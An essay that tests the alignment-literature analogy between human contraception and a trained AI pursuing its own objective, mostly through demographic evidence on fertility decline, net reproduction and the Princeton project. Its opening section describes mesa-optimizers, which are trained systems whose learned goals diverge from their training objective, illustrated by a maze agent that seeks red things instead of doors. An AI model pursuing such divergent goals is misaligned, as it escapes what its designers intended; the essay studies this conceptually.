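# Contraception, falling birth rates and how much of the human departure from genetic fitness was planned

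## The evolution analogy and the terms needed to test it

In almost every country, people now have far fewer children than their ancestors did two centuries ago. This fall is part of the demographic transition, the historical shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Vogl (2026), in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, finds that the transition began in Europe around 1800 and has since started or finished in virtually every population.

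Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, often cite contraception and the fall in births as proof that this effort can fail. They argue that natural selection shaped human minds for reproduction, and that those minds now plan to avoid it. In the same way, training that rewards a machine for one thing might produce a machine that plans for something else.

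The argument holds only if low birth rates are a real departure from what selection favours and if planning caused them. Neither condition is obviously true. Even the first needs evidence, because fitness depends less on births than on net reproduction, the number of daughters per woman who survive to the age of childbearing.

### Evolution as an optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues made the argument precise in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). In machine learning, engineers write an objective, a formula that scores performance, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters to improve the score, rather than setting them by hand. Hubinger and colleagues called this algorithm an optimizer and asked whether the resulting model might be one too.

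"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of candidates (outputs, policies, plans or strategies) for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. A system can produce good results without meeting this definition. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle very well, but it runs no search; a human designer searched among possible tools for the job. Most image classifiers are likewise products of optimization that do not themselves optimize.

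When training produces an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its product a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". Nobody writes down the mesa-optimizer's own objective, which is whatever standard happened to give good performance during training. In their toy example, an agent is trained to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. An agent that learns to seek red things scores as well in these mazes as one that learns to seek doors, but it does worse in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

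Evolution is an illustration from another domain, with natural selection as the base optimizer. Its objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on copies of one's genes through one's own descendants and those of relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that selection has built into them. Humans have such heuristics too, but their brains also search for ways to achieve ends, so they can do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. Those ends are not fitness, and hardly anyone cares how common their gene variants are in the population. People who do something new in pursuit of their own ends can therefore do very badly by the standard of selection, and Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as "a possible example".

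"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns in a footnote that the real situation with evolution is more complicated and that the comparison probably won't survive intense scrutiny. It calls the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". An analogy can convey an idea even if it is loose with the facts, but an existence proof works only if an optimization process did produce a system that searches, and that system's search led to results that are poor by the original standard.

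Whether human brains meet the definition is disputed. Even if they do, the example depends on people having decided to have fewer children. A wildflower that opens when the nights turn warm will set less seed if the climate shifts and warm nights arrive before the bees do. Its fitness drops because a heuristic no longer suits its surroundings, without any search taking place inside the plant. Human births could have fallen in much the same way, if people went on wanting what they had always wanted but those wants no longer led to a large family.

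The usefulness of the birth record therefore depends on how much of the fall in births came from explicit planning, which means comparing possible actions in the mind against a represented goal and choosing the one that serves it best. If planning accounts for a large share of the fall, then billions of people are a well-documented case of a product of optimization using its own search against the criterion that produced it. This would also match the prediction by Hubinger and colleagues that a mesa-optimizer in unfamiliar conditions will go on pursuing its own objective effectively, because it computes its behaviour directly from that objective. A couple who use a newly invented contraceptive to keep their family at two children look much like such an optimizer.

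If planning explained only a small share of the gap between human behaviour and genetic fitness, the gap would be just as wide, but it would be evidence about inherited dispositions that stop working when conditions change. Machines may well have faults of that sort, but the danger would differ from that of planning, because a machine acting on a misfiring habit does not look for a way around an obstacle. A small share would not show that humans are not optimizers, since people plan many other things, including computers. The alignment argument would lose one example, though it is the one with the best statistics.

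### Three grades of control

"Birth control" is too broad a term for this test because it covers behaviour that involves very different amounts of planning. Target planning means choosing a number of children and trying to have that many. Avoidance without a target means deliberately trying to prevent or delay a birth, with no family size in mind. Unintended limitation means having fewer births as a side effect of behaviour, such as marrying late, that has another purpose.

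Imagine a farming couple, Marie and Jean, who end up with three children. In one version of their lives, they marry when she is 22 and agree early on that the farm can give three children a start in life. They have all three within seven years, then practise withdrawal without fail until Marie is past childbearing. This is target planning, because they chose the number first and changed their conduct when they reached it.

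In another version they never discuss a number. Marie is ill after the first birth, so they avoid another pregnancy for a couple of years. The harvest fails after the second, and they do the same. Later they move, and then a parent is dying, and each time another baby seems a bad idea for now. When Marie turns 45 they have three children, a total neither of them aimed at, though they had a reason each time they avoided a pregnancy.

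Or suppose that Jean cannot marry until his father hands over the land, and Marie is 33 at the wedding. She nurses each baby for two years or more because every mother in the village does. Jean spends the summers away with the herds. They have three children, do nothing to prevent a fourth, and would have welcomed one.

The priest records the same three baptisms in all these cases. As with the bottle cap, the outcome does not show which process produced it, so a low birth rate alone is not evidence of planning.

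Target planning comes closest to the definition of an optimizer, since the couple keep a goal in mind and judge their conduct against it for twenty years. Avoidance without a target is also explicit planning, but over a short horizon. Marie and Jean compare having a baby this year with not having one this year, so they only partly planned the low total. With unintended limitation, births are not part of the plan at all. The late wedding may still result from long calculation about land and money, and one could count that as human goals overriding fitness. But it is a weaker case than the one in the alignment literature, which involves a decision about children.

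Real couples combine these causes. Marie might marry late because of the land and then stop at three children on purpose, so her small family would have both an unplanned cause and a planned one.

### How demographers count births

The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would bear if she had children at the current birth rate for each age. Our World in Data's *Fertility rate, total* (2026) gives the United Nations definition, which also assumes she survives to the end of her reproductive years. To calculate the rate, statisticians sort women in a single calendar year into seven five-year age groups, from 15–19 to 45–49. They divide each group's births that year by its number of women, add the seven results, and multiply by five, because a woman spends five years in each group. If the seven rates add up to 0.4 births per woman per year, the total fertility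 rate is 2.

No woman lives her whole life under one year's birth rates. If many women put off a birth, the rate drops that year even if they all have the child later. Women who are only delaying births can therefore appear, for a time, to be choosing smaller families.

Estimating the effect of planning also requires an estimate of births without it. The French demographer Louis Henry introduced the concept of natural fertility in 1953, at first for populations that practise no birth control. He refined it in 1961, according to the encyclopedia entry *Natural Fertility*. Under his refined definition, a couple controls their fertility if their behaviour depends on how many children they already have and changes once they reach the most they want. Demographers call this parity-specific control, where parity is the number of children a woman has borne. Natural fertility is then fertility in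 a population whose couples do nothing to stop at a chosen number.

Natural fertility is far below the biological maximum. With no abstinence, breastfeeding, contraception, abortion or disease, the average woman would bear about 15 children, according to *Fertility Regulation* (Cleland and Potter, 2019). Women in pre-modern societies typically averaged between 4.5 and 6.5. The difference came mostly from prolonged breastfeeding and marriage customs that restricted sex.

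*The Demographic Transition* (Coale, 1984) describes how those customs worked. In eighteenth-century western Europe, women first married at an average age of 23 to 28, depending on the place, and at least a tenth never married, so only about half the women of childbearing age were married at any given time. In India, girls married very early, but widows, who made up 12 to 15 percent of women of childbearing age, could not remarry. The !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, had a total fertility rate of a little over four. !Kung mothers nursed each child about every fifteen minutes for more than three years, which suppresses ovulation, and their births came about four years apart. An anthropologist who lived among them reported that the women wanted many children and called God cruel for not sending more.

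The !Kung are a very clear case of unintended limits on births. They show that births per woman can fall from fifteen to five without planning, so any effect of planning should be measured from five.

Henry's test detects stopping, and therefore target planning, but it can miss other avoidance of births. If Marie and Jean avoid a birth whenever times are bad, however many children they have, the test classes them as a natural-fertility couple. Statistics that show natural fertility can thus rule out widespread stopping without ruling out avoidance. Cleland and Potter mention a dispute about this in pre-modern Europe, where some researchers think couples delayed births in hard times. They judge that the evidence on balance points to an absence of deliberate control, "certainly in the form of limitation of family size".

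### When births fell

The decline began in France, where couples in some départements had few children within marriage from the late eighteenth century. By 1830 the birth rate in those départements was down to 20 per thousand people, a level that Coale says other parts of Europe reached only in the twentieth century. Hardly any other European province followed before 1870, apart from places just across the French border, such as Geneva. Coale's project at Princeton traced fertility in about 700 provinces and dated the start of each decline to the point where births within marriage had fallen by a tenth. The decline spread quickly after 1870, and half the provinces reached that point between 1890 and 1920. Births within marriage eventually fell by at least half in nearly all of them.

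In Sweden, which has the oldest national system of vital statistics, the total fertility rate was around 4.5 before the transition and began a sustained fall in 1880. Vogl calculates that it dropped by 1.7 children between 1900 and 1950, and by another 0.7 by 2000.

Outside Europe and the countries that Europeans settled, most declines began after 1950 and from a higher level, often six or more births per woman. Singapore's rate fell from 6.3 in 1959 to 1.9 in 1977. In *Demographic Transitions*, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026) fitted a plateau, a straight decline and a second plateau to each country's birth rate, and estimated that the decline began in 1884 in Great Britain, 1956 in Brazil, 1959 in Turkey and 1994 in Ethiopia. Later declines have also been much faster. Completed declines that began before 1870 took more than 150 years on average, while those that began between 1960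 and 1990 took about 35. That is little more than a generation, far too short for selection to have remade human psychology. In the terms of the analogy, conditions changed around a trained system that stayed the same.

The world's total fertility rate halved from 5.0 in 1950 to 2.5 by the time Cleland and Potter wrote. The latest official figure, from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), is 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Rates still differ widely by region. Vogl gives 1.3 for East and Southeast Asia and 4.3 for sub-Saharan Africa.

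The world's fertility rate is now close to replacement level, the rate at which each generation of women just replaces itself. That is about 2.1 children per woman in rich countries and nearer 2.2 globally, because more girls in poor countries die before they can have children. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write, "As of 2026, humanity is likely below replacement fertility", in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). In the United Nations' central projection, the world is still two decades away from falling below replacement, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

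Contraception spread as births fell. According to Cleland and Potter, the proportion of couples who consciously try to prevent pregnancy has risen from close to zero to about two-thirds over the past two centuries. This figure combines couples who have reached their chosen number of children with couples who are only delaying the next birth, and it doesn't show why either group wanted fewer children than their grandparents had, so it is weaker evidence of planning than it first appears.

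### Coale's three preconditions

In 1973, summarizing early results from the Princeton project, Coale named three preconditions for a lasting fall in births within marriage. Fertility must lie within "the calculus of conscious choice", by which he meant that people find it morally and socially acceptable to decide how many children to have. Couples must see an advantage in having fewer children, and they must have effective methods of preventing births.

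Lesthaeghe and Vanderhoeft (2001), in *Ready, Willing, and Able*, turned the list into a small model. A couple is willing if birth control is legitimate in their eyes, ready if it would benefit them, and able if they have the means. Each condition gets a score between 0 and 1, and the couple's degree of control is the lowest of the scores:

S = min(R, W, A)

If a couple scores 0.8 on readiness, 0.7 on willingness and 0.2 on ability, their control is 0.2, the lowest of the three. If a good contraceptive raises their ability to 0.9, their control rises to 0.7, and willingness becomes the limit.

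Of Coale's conditions, conscious choice concerns planning most directly, but scholars interpret it in two ways. An article in N-IUSSP, an online magazine of population research, calls it a "decisive cognitive precondition", meaning that people must first come to think of family size as something they can decide. Lesthaeghe and Vanderhoeft treat it as moral permission, which is closer to Coale's own explanation. The difference matters for the analogy because, if people lacked the idea of choosing, planning family size was itself new and could have set off the decline. If they lacked only permission, they may have been able to plan all along, and the change was the end of a prohibition. Some field evidence favours the cognitive reading. Cleland and Potter cite testimony from North India, Bangladesh, Thailand and Mali that people had found the idea of regulating births unthinkable or had not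 known how to do it. Both readings concern planning for a target family size, and Coale's list does not separately mention avoiding births without a target.

The advantage of a small family is a reason to plan, and it can change while people's capacity to plan stays the same. If schooling becomes more expensive, for example, a couple who could always have stopped at three children now have a reason to. Techniques are even less closely tied to planning. Withdrawal is old enough to be mentioned in the Old Testament, and the same technique can serve couples who want to wait a year or couples who want no more children.

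Because all three conditions must hold at once, births can fall after a change in any one of them. In the worked example, the couple's wish for fewer children stayed constant, and births fell because of a contraceptive. Planning was necessary for that fall, but it was also present earlier, when the couple were having more children than they wanted.

Vogl reports that demographers generally give weight to all three conditions, while economists have typically taken conscious choice for granted, regarded the means to limit births as usually available to some degree, and explained the fall in births by the advantages of a small family. If the economists are right, planning was always present, and other causes affected births through it. Planning would then help explain how Swedish births fell after 1880, but not why they had not fallen a century earlier.

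## How far low birth rates depart from fitness, and since when

Swedish women in the late eighteenth century had about three times as many children as Swedish women have now, but many of those children died young, so the fall in births overstates the loss of fitness. Net reproduction corrects for this, and it is roughly the product of three numbers:

net reproduction = total fertility rate × share of births that are girls × share of girls who survive to childbearing age

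Demographers count only daughters so that they can compare one generation of mothers with the next. Suppose women average five births, 48.8 percent of babies are girls, and half the girls live to childbearing age. Then net reproduction is 5 × 0.488 × 0.5 = 1.22, and each generation of mothers is 22 percent larger than the last. If births fall to four while survival rises to three-quarters, net reproduction is 4 × 0.488 × 0.75 = 1.46, so the population grows faster even though women have one child fewer. At 1.5 births and almost complete survival, net reproduction is 1.5 × 0.488 × 0.98 = 0.72, and each generation is 28 percent smaller than the last.

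According to Vogl, if birth and death rates stay fixed and nobody migrates, the yearly growth rate settles at about the natural logarithm of net reproduction, divided by the length of a generation. With generations of 29 years, the first population above would grow by 0.7 percent a year and the last would shrink by 1.1 percent.

Over a whole population, net reproduction already includes the part of inclusive fitness that comes from helping relatives. A nephew who survives because of his aunt's help is counted among his mother's surviving children.

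### The Swedish record

Statistics Sweden's *Historisk statistik för Sverige* (1969) lists births per woman for every five-year period from 1751, and the numbers of boys and girls born. Girls' share of births stayed between 48.5 and 49 percent.

The survival figures are estimates. Vogl puts Swedish life expectancy at 45 years in 1850, 52 in 1900 and 71 in 1950. He finds that in standard mortality tables, a 1 percent rise in life expectancy goes with a rise of about 0.9 percent in the share of people who reach the average age of childbearing. Assuming that 95 percent of girls reached that age at the death rates of 1950, about 72 percent did in 1900 and 63 percent in 1850. The table's figures for the years between are based on an assumed steady rise in life expectancy. The last row is based on a rate of 1.42 births from *Demographics of Sweden* and an assumed survival rate of 99 percent.

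| Period | Births per woman | Girls surviving to childbearing age | Net reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1846–50 | 4.28 | 63% | 1.32 |
| 1876–80 | 4.51 | 68% | 1.49 |
| 1896–1900 | 4.05 | 72% | 1.42 |
| 1906–10 | 3.76 | 76% | 1.39 |
| 1916–20 | 2.94 | 80% | 1.14 |
| 1921–25 | 2.58 | 83% | 1.04 |
| 1931–35 | 1.77 | 87% | 0.75 |
| 1946–50 | 2.45 | 95% | 1.13 |
| 2025 | 1.42 | 99% | 0.68 |

These estimates are accurate to perhaps a few hundredths, and errors of that size would not change the pattern. Swedish births began their long fall in 1880. By 1910 they were down by 17 percent, but net reproduction was down by only 7 percent and still higher than in 1850. The large drop in net reproduction came between 1910 and 1935. Vogl calculates that by 1917 births had fallen enough to cancel the whole gain in life expectancy since the eighteenth century, returning the underlying growth rate to its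 pre-1800 average. Ten years later reproduction was below replacement. At the birth rate of 1926–30, women would have had an average of only 1.01 daughters even if every girl had lived.

Swedish fertility then recovered to 2.37 children per woman in 1966, more than enough for the population to replace itself. The departure from fitness in Sweden therefore began around 1920 rather than 1880, and it was not continuous afterwards.

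In France, however, births fell many decades before deaths did. With no fall in deaths to offset the decline, reproduction must have dropped almost as soon as births did.

Swedish women averaged about 4.5 births in the second half of the eighteenth century. If reproduction then was about what it was in 1917, as Vogl's comparison implies, women today could match it with 2.4 births. So better survival offsets about two of the three births per woman that have disappeared, and the remaining one is the departure from past reproduction.

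### Births and surviving children

That accounting does not show that parents had fewer children because more of them survived, though they might have. Parents who badly want at least two surviving children, and expect to lose one in four, might have four to be safe and end up with three on average. Demographers call this hoarding. Once almost every child survives, these parents can stop at two. If hoarding were common, falling child mortality could explain the departure from fitness by itself, because it would reduce the number of surviving children as well as the number of births.

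The evidence is against it. According to Vogl, researchers in many settings have found that parents replace some of the children they lose, but have found little sign of hoarding, which means having extra children in case some die. Most child deaths come early in life, so a couple can wait and have another baby if one dies. Economic models also count against it. Parents lose what they have spent on a child who dies, so lower mortality makes each surviving child cheaper, and in these models parents respond by having fewer births but more surviving children.

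Ager, Worm Hansen and Sandholt Jensen (2018) treated the arrival of the smallpox vaccine in Sweden as a natural experiment. According to Vogl, they found that the vaccine reduced deaths in early life and that births then fell, but the number of surviving children did not.

Deaths can raise birth rates without much planning, for example because a mother who loses a nursing baby becomes fertile again sooner. Nobles and colleagues (2015), in a study Vogl also describes, looked for this effect in Indonesia after the Indian Ocean tsunami. Birth rates rose among parents who had lost children and in the wider communities where many had died. But the deaths of children under two, who might still have been nursing, predicted later births no better than the deaths of older children. The rise is therefore better explained by parents and communities replacing those who died than by mothers becoming fertile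 sooner.

Family records from Finland show how far better child survival can make up for fewer births. Liu, Rotkirch and Lummaa (2012), in *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, followed 1,947 mothers from three parishes who had their first child between 1880 and 1979. Those who started in the 1880s averaged 5.3 births, and 73 percent of their children reached age 15. Those who started in the 1950s averaged 2.4 births, and 99 percent of their children reached that age. Yet the average mother in both groups had 2.0 children who became parents themselves, so by that count the two groups were equally fit.

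The Finnish result leaves out women who never had a child, about a quarter of those who lived to 45. For two-thirds of the mothers, Liu and colleagues also lacked complete records of which children became parents, so they estimated from the children they could trace. Survival can't rise above 100 percent, so it can't keep offsetting the fall in births once mothers average fewer than two.

### Three benchmarks

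How far low birth rates depart from fitness depends on the baseline. At least three are reasonable: the reproductive success of people's ancestors, the level that keeps a population's size constant, and the most that people could achieve with the resources they now have.

| Benchmark | Net reproduction | Sweden's shortfall in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average before 1800 | about 1.14 | 40% |
| Replacement | 1.00 | 32% |
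| Eighteenth-century births with today's survival | 2.15 | 68% |
| Eight births with today's survival | 3.84 | 82% |

The last two rows are estimates of the attainable maximum. One uses the old birth rate, which late marriage held down. The other uses eight births per woman, a level that whole populations have rarely exceeded.

Measured against replacement, the world as a whole has barely departed from fitness, at 2.25 births per woman, but regions differ widely. Applying the same estimate of survival to Vogl's regional figures gives net reproduction of about 0.6 in East and Southeast Asia and about 1.8 in sub-Saharan Africa. The African figure is higher than any in the Swedish table because sub-Saharan Africa has birth rates close to those of eighteenth-century Sweden but much lower mortality.

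The attainable maximum is the hardest benchmark to estimate, because children compete for food and care, and more of them may die in a very large family. Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson (2012), in *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*, measured this effect using surveys of 101,195 mothers in 27 African countries. After allowing for the mother's height, education and wealth, they found that each extra birth lowered each child's odds of surviving to age five by 14 percent.

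A mother must have many births before the losses from lower child survival outweigh the gains from having more children. If a mother of five has children with the average odds of survival in the surveys, 5.9 survivors for every death, she can expect 4.3 surviving children. With ten births, the odds for each child drop to 2.8 to one, but she can expect 7.4 survivors. The expected number of survivors peaks at around fifteen births. In the full model of Lawson and colleagues, the peak is similar for Mali, the country in their sample with the highest child mortality, at about 14 births for the best-placed mothers and 19 for the worst-placed.

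No population comes near this peak. Taken literally, the model implies that people have always fallen far short of the attainable maximum, with or without contraception. But fewer than one in twenty of the mothers had more than ten births, so the peak lies beyond most of the data. The model also leaves out the mother's risk of dying and the physical toll of pregnancy, and Lawson and colleagues conclude that burdens they did not measure must hold family size down. The true maximum is probably well below fourteen, though it is still well above 1.42.

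The attainable maximum is nevertheless the benchmark that fits the analogy with AI. Natural selection favours variants that leave more copies than their rivals, so the average member's relative fitness is the same whether the population is growing or dying out. Past reproduction and replacement are benchmarks for population growth. Whether a mind is pursuing fitness depends on whether the same person, with the same resources, could have left more descendants by acting differently.

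### Whether small families pay off later

Parents with two children can give each of them more schooling and a larger inheritance than parents with six. If those advantages help the children marry well and raise families, and carry over to the grandchildren, the smaller family might eventually leave more descendants, and low fertility would not be a departure from fitness.

Several theorists have built mathematical models in which the idea works, and something like the mechanism exists in societies where sons inherit land or herds. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, describe a natural experiment in rural Ethiopia. Men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children in families that passed land down to their sons, but siblings made little difference in families that had received land from a government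 redistribution scheme. Even so, parents in societies with inherited land or herds usually favoured one heir or kept some of their children from marrying, rather than having fewer children.

The strategy succeeds only if the advantage is large or lasts for many generations. If a couple have two children instead of four, each of those two must have twice as many children as each child of the larger family for the couple to catch up in the next generation. If the advantage is only 10 percent in each generation, the smaller family needs more than seven generations to catch up.

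In an early test, *Fertility and Fitness among Albuquerque Men* (1995), Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues recruited men at service stations in New Mexico and compared the men's family sizes with how their children had fared. Men with fewer children had better-educated or richer children, but those children were no more likely to survive and did not have more children of their own. The test was imperfect because it used a convenience sample, included no women and followed only one generation of offspring, whereas the hypothesised gains may take longer to appear.

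Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) reported a much stronger test, from Sweden, in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They began with all live births at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, traced 13,672 of these people, and used national registers to find their descendants up to the end of 2009. They also knew how many children the cohort's parents had, which gave them outcomes for three generations of those parents' descendants.

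The data supported the first half of the hypothesis. Among cohort members from families of one or two children, 15 percent went to university, compared with 10 percent from families of five or six. Children from small families also had better school marks and higher adult incomes, and the benefit was greatest when their parents were already well off. A little of this benefit remained among the parents' great-grandchildren.

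The second half failed because coming from a small family did not make the next generations more likely to survive to 16 or to marry, or lead them to have more children. If anything, the descendants of large families had slightly more children.

Goodman and colleagues then estimated how many more children each living descendant of a cohort member would have at the Swedish birth and death rates of 2009, given the descendant's age, sex and children so far. A childless woman of 39, for instance, had about a 7 percent chance of giving birth that year. They weighted each estimate by how closely the descendant was related to the cohort member, one half for a child and one quarter for a grandchild, and added up the results.

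This long-run total rose in a straight line with the number of children a person had, in richer and poorer families alike, and the correlation between the two was 0.84. If moderate-sized families did best in the long run, the total would have levelled off and then fallen as the number of children increased. Cohort members averaged 1.7 children, and Goodman and colleagues conclude that the best number for their fitness was "far above" that.

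Small families might still make up the difference after the fourth generation, but this is unlikely. They had half as many descendants by then, and the educational advantage that is supposed to compensate for this was fading quickly. The size of the parents' family accounted for 2.0 percent of the variation in university entry among their children, 1.1 percent among their grandchildren and 0.3 percent among their great-grandchildren.

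Two other doubts are more serious. People who have many children may be healthier or luckier than those who have few, which would hide some of the disadvantages of a large family. Sweden also has an unusually generous welfare state, so a fifth child there may do less harm to the other four than it would elsewhere. Either could make the line too straight. Neither seems likely to bring the best number of children down to 1.7, and Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, in their review of the wider literature, judge modern families to be "much smaller than any optimizing model would predict".

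### A species of eight billion

A blunter objection is that more than eight billion people now carry human genes, far more than at any earlier time. Since natural selection favors genes that get copied, the supposed departure from fitness looks on this view like a great success.

Human numbers grew rapidly because deaths fell before births did, and growth continues for decades after fertility drops below replacement. A population that has been growing contains many young adults, so births can exceed deaths even if each couple has few children. Vogl gives the example of China, where the total fertility rate fell below 2.1 more than thirty years ago but deaths began to outnumber births only in the last few years. World population growth peaked at just over 2 percent a year in the 1960s, and the United Nations expects the population to start shrinking before the end of this century.

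For a single country, migration widens the gap between the two measures. Sweden's population is officially forecast to grow by 6 percent by 2050 and 18 percent by 2100, according to *Swedes are becoming more numerous*, an article from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. With net reproduction at 0.68, Swedish births cannot produce this growth over 75 years, so most of it has to come from immigration.

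The objection is partly right. People also used their ability to plan when they developed vaccines and cleaned up their drinking water, which kept alive hundreds of millions of children who then had children of their own. Over the past two centuries, human ingenuity has probably added far more copies of human genes than small families have prevented. Anyone who cites contraception as evidence that minds escape the process that shaped them should weigh that gain against it.

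A large population results from past reproduction and doesn't change how a person's choices now affect their number of descendants. The children of Goodman's cohort had 1.8 children each on average, so a cohort member with four children could expect about seven grandchildren, and one with two could expect between three and four, whatever the size of the population.

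## The view that deliberate birth control drove the decline

The simplest explanation for small families is that couples set out to have them. On this view, married couples before the transition did not deliberately limit how many children they had. Late marriage and long breastfeeding held births down, but people had other reasons for both. Then, in the late eighteenth century, the idea of stopping after a certain number of children took hold in France and spread. According to Cleland and Potter, by 1930 the decline had spread across Christian Europe, including poor farming countries such as Hungary and Bulgaria, and through the populations Europeans had founded overseas. If that account is right, most of the fall in births came from couples aiming for a target number of children.

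This explanation does not depend on new technology. *The Historical Fertility Transition* (Guinnane, 2010) cites surveys from Germany, France and the United States which found that married couples still relied mainly on withdrawal and abstinence in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Manufacturers had made rubber condoms since 1855, but even in the early 1900s a year's supply cost a Berlin worker ten to fifteen days' wages.

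However, even crude methods can greatly reduce births. Guinnane describes a model by Paul David and Warren Sanderson in which a couple who have sex five times per cycle without contraception have about nine births in twenty years of marriage. If they use a method with a failure rate of 12.5 percent, roughly that of withdrawal in modern populations, and neglect it a tenth of the time, they have three. Determined couples could therefore have produced the whole historical decline using withdrawal, which is an ancient technique.

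### Signs of stopping in birth records

Parish registers record baptisms but not couples' intentions, so Louis Henry looked for the pattern of births that would appear if couples deliberately stopped having children. When couples do nothing to stop, a wife's chance of giving birth in a given year falls slowly through her thirties and steeply after forty. When couples stop at a chosen number, wives in their early twenties still give birth at almost the old rate, because few have reached that number, but the rate for wives in their late thirties falls sharply. If couples are stopping, 35-year-old wives who married at 20 will also have fewer further births than those who married at 30, because they have had longer to reach their chosen number.

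In 1974 Coale and James Trussell reduced the age pattern to a formula. They wrote the birth rate of married women at age a as

r(a) = M × n(a) × e^(m × v(a))

Here n(a) is the typical rate at age a under natural fertility, and v(a) describes how far rates at that age typically fall below n(a) in populations that use contraception. The value of v(a) is zero at ages 20–24 and grows more negative with age. M scales the rates at all ages equally. The index m measures how much faster births drop off with age than under natural fertility. It is 0 if there is no sign of stopping, and 1 if the drop is as steep as in the contracepting populations that Coale and Trussell took as their standard.

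The table below applies the formula with rounded schedules, taking v(a) as 0, −0.3, −0.7, −1.0, −1.4 and −1.7 for the six age groups. At ages 35–39, for example, the natural rate is 320 births a year per 1,000 wives, and with m = 1 it becomes 320 × e^(−1.0), or 118.

| Age of wife | Natural fertility | Stopping (M = 1, m = 1) | Longer gaps (M = 0.63, m = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 460 | 460 | 291 |
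| 25–29 | 430 | 319 | 272 |
| 30–34 | 400 | 199 | 253 |
| 35–39 | 320 | 118 | 203 |
| 40–44 | 170 | 42 | 108 |
| 45–49 | 20 | 4 | 13 |
| Births per woman married throughout | 9.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

England's decline looks like the result of couples stopping once they had the number of children they wanted. Bhattacharya and Chakraborty (2014) report in *Contraception and the Fertility Transition* that by the late nineteenth century, birth rates within marriage were falling in every age group except 20–24. English marriages of 1860 that lasted at least twenty years produced an average of 6.16 births, compared with 2.43 for those of 1915. About 33 percent of women born between 1840 and 1869 had two children or fewer, compared with 57.5 percent of those born in the next thirty years.

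The last column of the table shows that the index, like Henry's test, does not detect spacing. The couples in that column have as few children as the couples who stop, but they leave longer gaps between births from the start of marriage, so m stays at zero. Henry and his successors accepted this because couples can space births for reasons unrelated to family size.

Couples can also space births to reach a target. Suppose Marie and Jean, the farming couple from earlier, settle on three children at their wedding but don't trust withdrawal. If they start using it only after the third child, every failure gives them more children than they planned, so starting earlier is safer. Guinnane cites theoretical work that reaches this conclusion for cautious couples with unreliable methods, and several studies that found widespread spacing early in the transition. Better methods may later have allowed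 couples to switch from spacing to stopping, in which case a rising m would reflect a change of technique among people who were already planning. A low m is therefore poor evidence against target planning, even though a high m is good evidence for it.

### The Princeton project

The Princeton European Fertility Project, which Coale led in the 1960s and 1970s, gathered the largest body of evidence for this view. Most of the hundreds of provinces its researchers studied had no records of births by the mother's age, so they used an index called I_g. It divides the number of births to a province's married women by the number those women would have had at the 1920s birth rates of married Hutterites, a North American religious community with extremely high fertility. Between 1881 and 1910 the index averaged 0.80 in Bruges and 0.50 in Liège, so wives in Liège had half as many births as Hutterite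 wives of the same ages.

Under the prevailing theory at the time, fertility would fall only after mortality fell and the economy advanced. As Vogl recounts, the project found that industrialization and child mortality were both only weakly related to the decline. Births fell in France before they fell in England, although England industrialized first. The starting dates fit geography better, with the decline beginning around Paris and spreading gradually into adjacent regions.

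The decline in fertility also followed language. In Belgium, Ron Lesthaeghe matched 70 French-speaking villages with neighbouring Dutch-speaking villages in similar economic conditions. Fertility fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the 70 pairs, and on average it started to fall there twenty years earlier. *Fertility and Modernity* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2021) reports this result and adds other comparisons. In 1880, 59 percent of people in Liège and 61 percent in Bruges could read, but fertility began to fall in 1875 in French-speaking Liège and in 1905 in Dutch-speaking Bruges. Literacy was also similar in Barcelona and Bilbao, but fertility began to fall sixty years earlier in Barcelona, where people spoke Catalan, a relative of French, than in Bilbao, in the Basque Country. Within France, fertility in two départements in Brittany, where the traditional language was far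 from French, took until 1905 to fall by 10 percent.

The matched villages are the best evidence here, since two cities can differ in many ways besides language and literacy. Couples in villages a few kilometres apart, with similar economies, had much the same reasons to want fewer children. Lesthaeghe found that Flemings and Walloons along the border seldom married each other and did not adopt each other's attitudes to fertility.

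Economists have attacked the project's statistics, particularly its dates. Guinnane reports that I_g did not perform in simulations as the project's researchers had claimed. A provincial average can easily hide an early start. If one couple in ten halved their births, the province's total would drop by 5 percent, half the fall the project required to record a decline. Studies of smaller places often find earlier declines. In five of fourteen German villages, couples who married between 1800 and 1824 already showed significant control of births within marriage. The United States also does not fit a decline that began everywhere at the end of the century, because the total fertility rate of white Americans fell from 7.04 in 1800 to 3.56 in 1900.

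These errors matter because some demographers used the dates to argue that no economic force could have caused the decline. They said births had fallen too quickly and in too many places at once. That argument fails if the decline actually began at different times and built up slowly. Inaccurate dates also weaken any measured correlation with industrialization, which may partly explain why the project found only a weak link. But they should also have weakened the contrast between languages, which is still sharp.

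### From France outwards

Spolaore and Wacziarg reanalysed the project's data using a new measure, the linguistic distance between each European region and France, and followed fertility from 1830 to 1970. They found births fell earlier in regions whose languages were closer to French. The result held when they controlled for traditional family types, distance from coal deposits, and linguistic distance from English and other languages. Distance from English is a useful check because industry spread from England. If language were only a proxy for trade and factories, closeness to English should have mattered more than closeness to French.

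Economic conditions also mattered. Regions with more education, lower infant mortality and larger cities had lower fertility throughout the period. Spolaore and Wacziarg therefore treat a change in costs or benefits as necessary but not sufficient for births to fall, because couples also had to abandon the norms that governed births within marriage. Distance from France delayed the change, but every population in their data eventually had small families.

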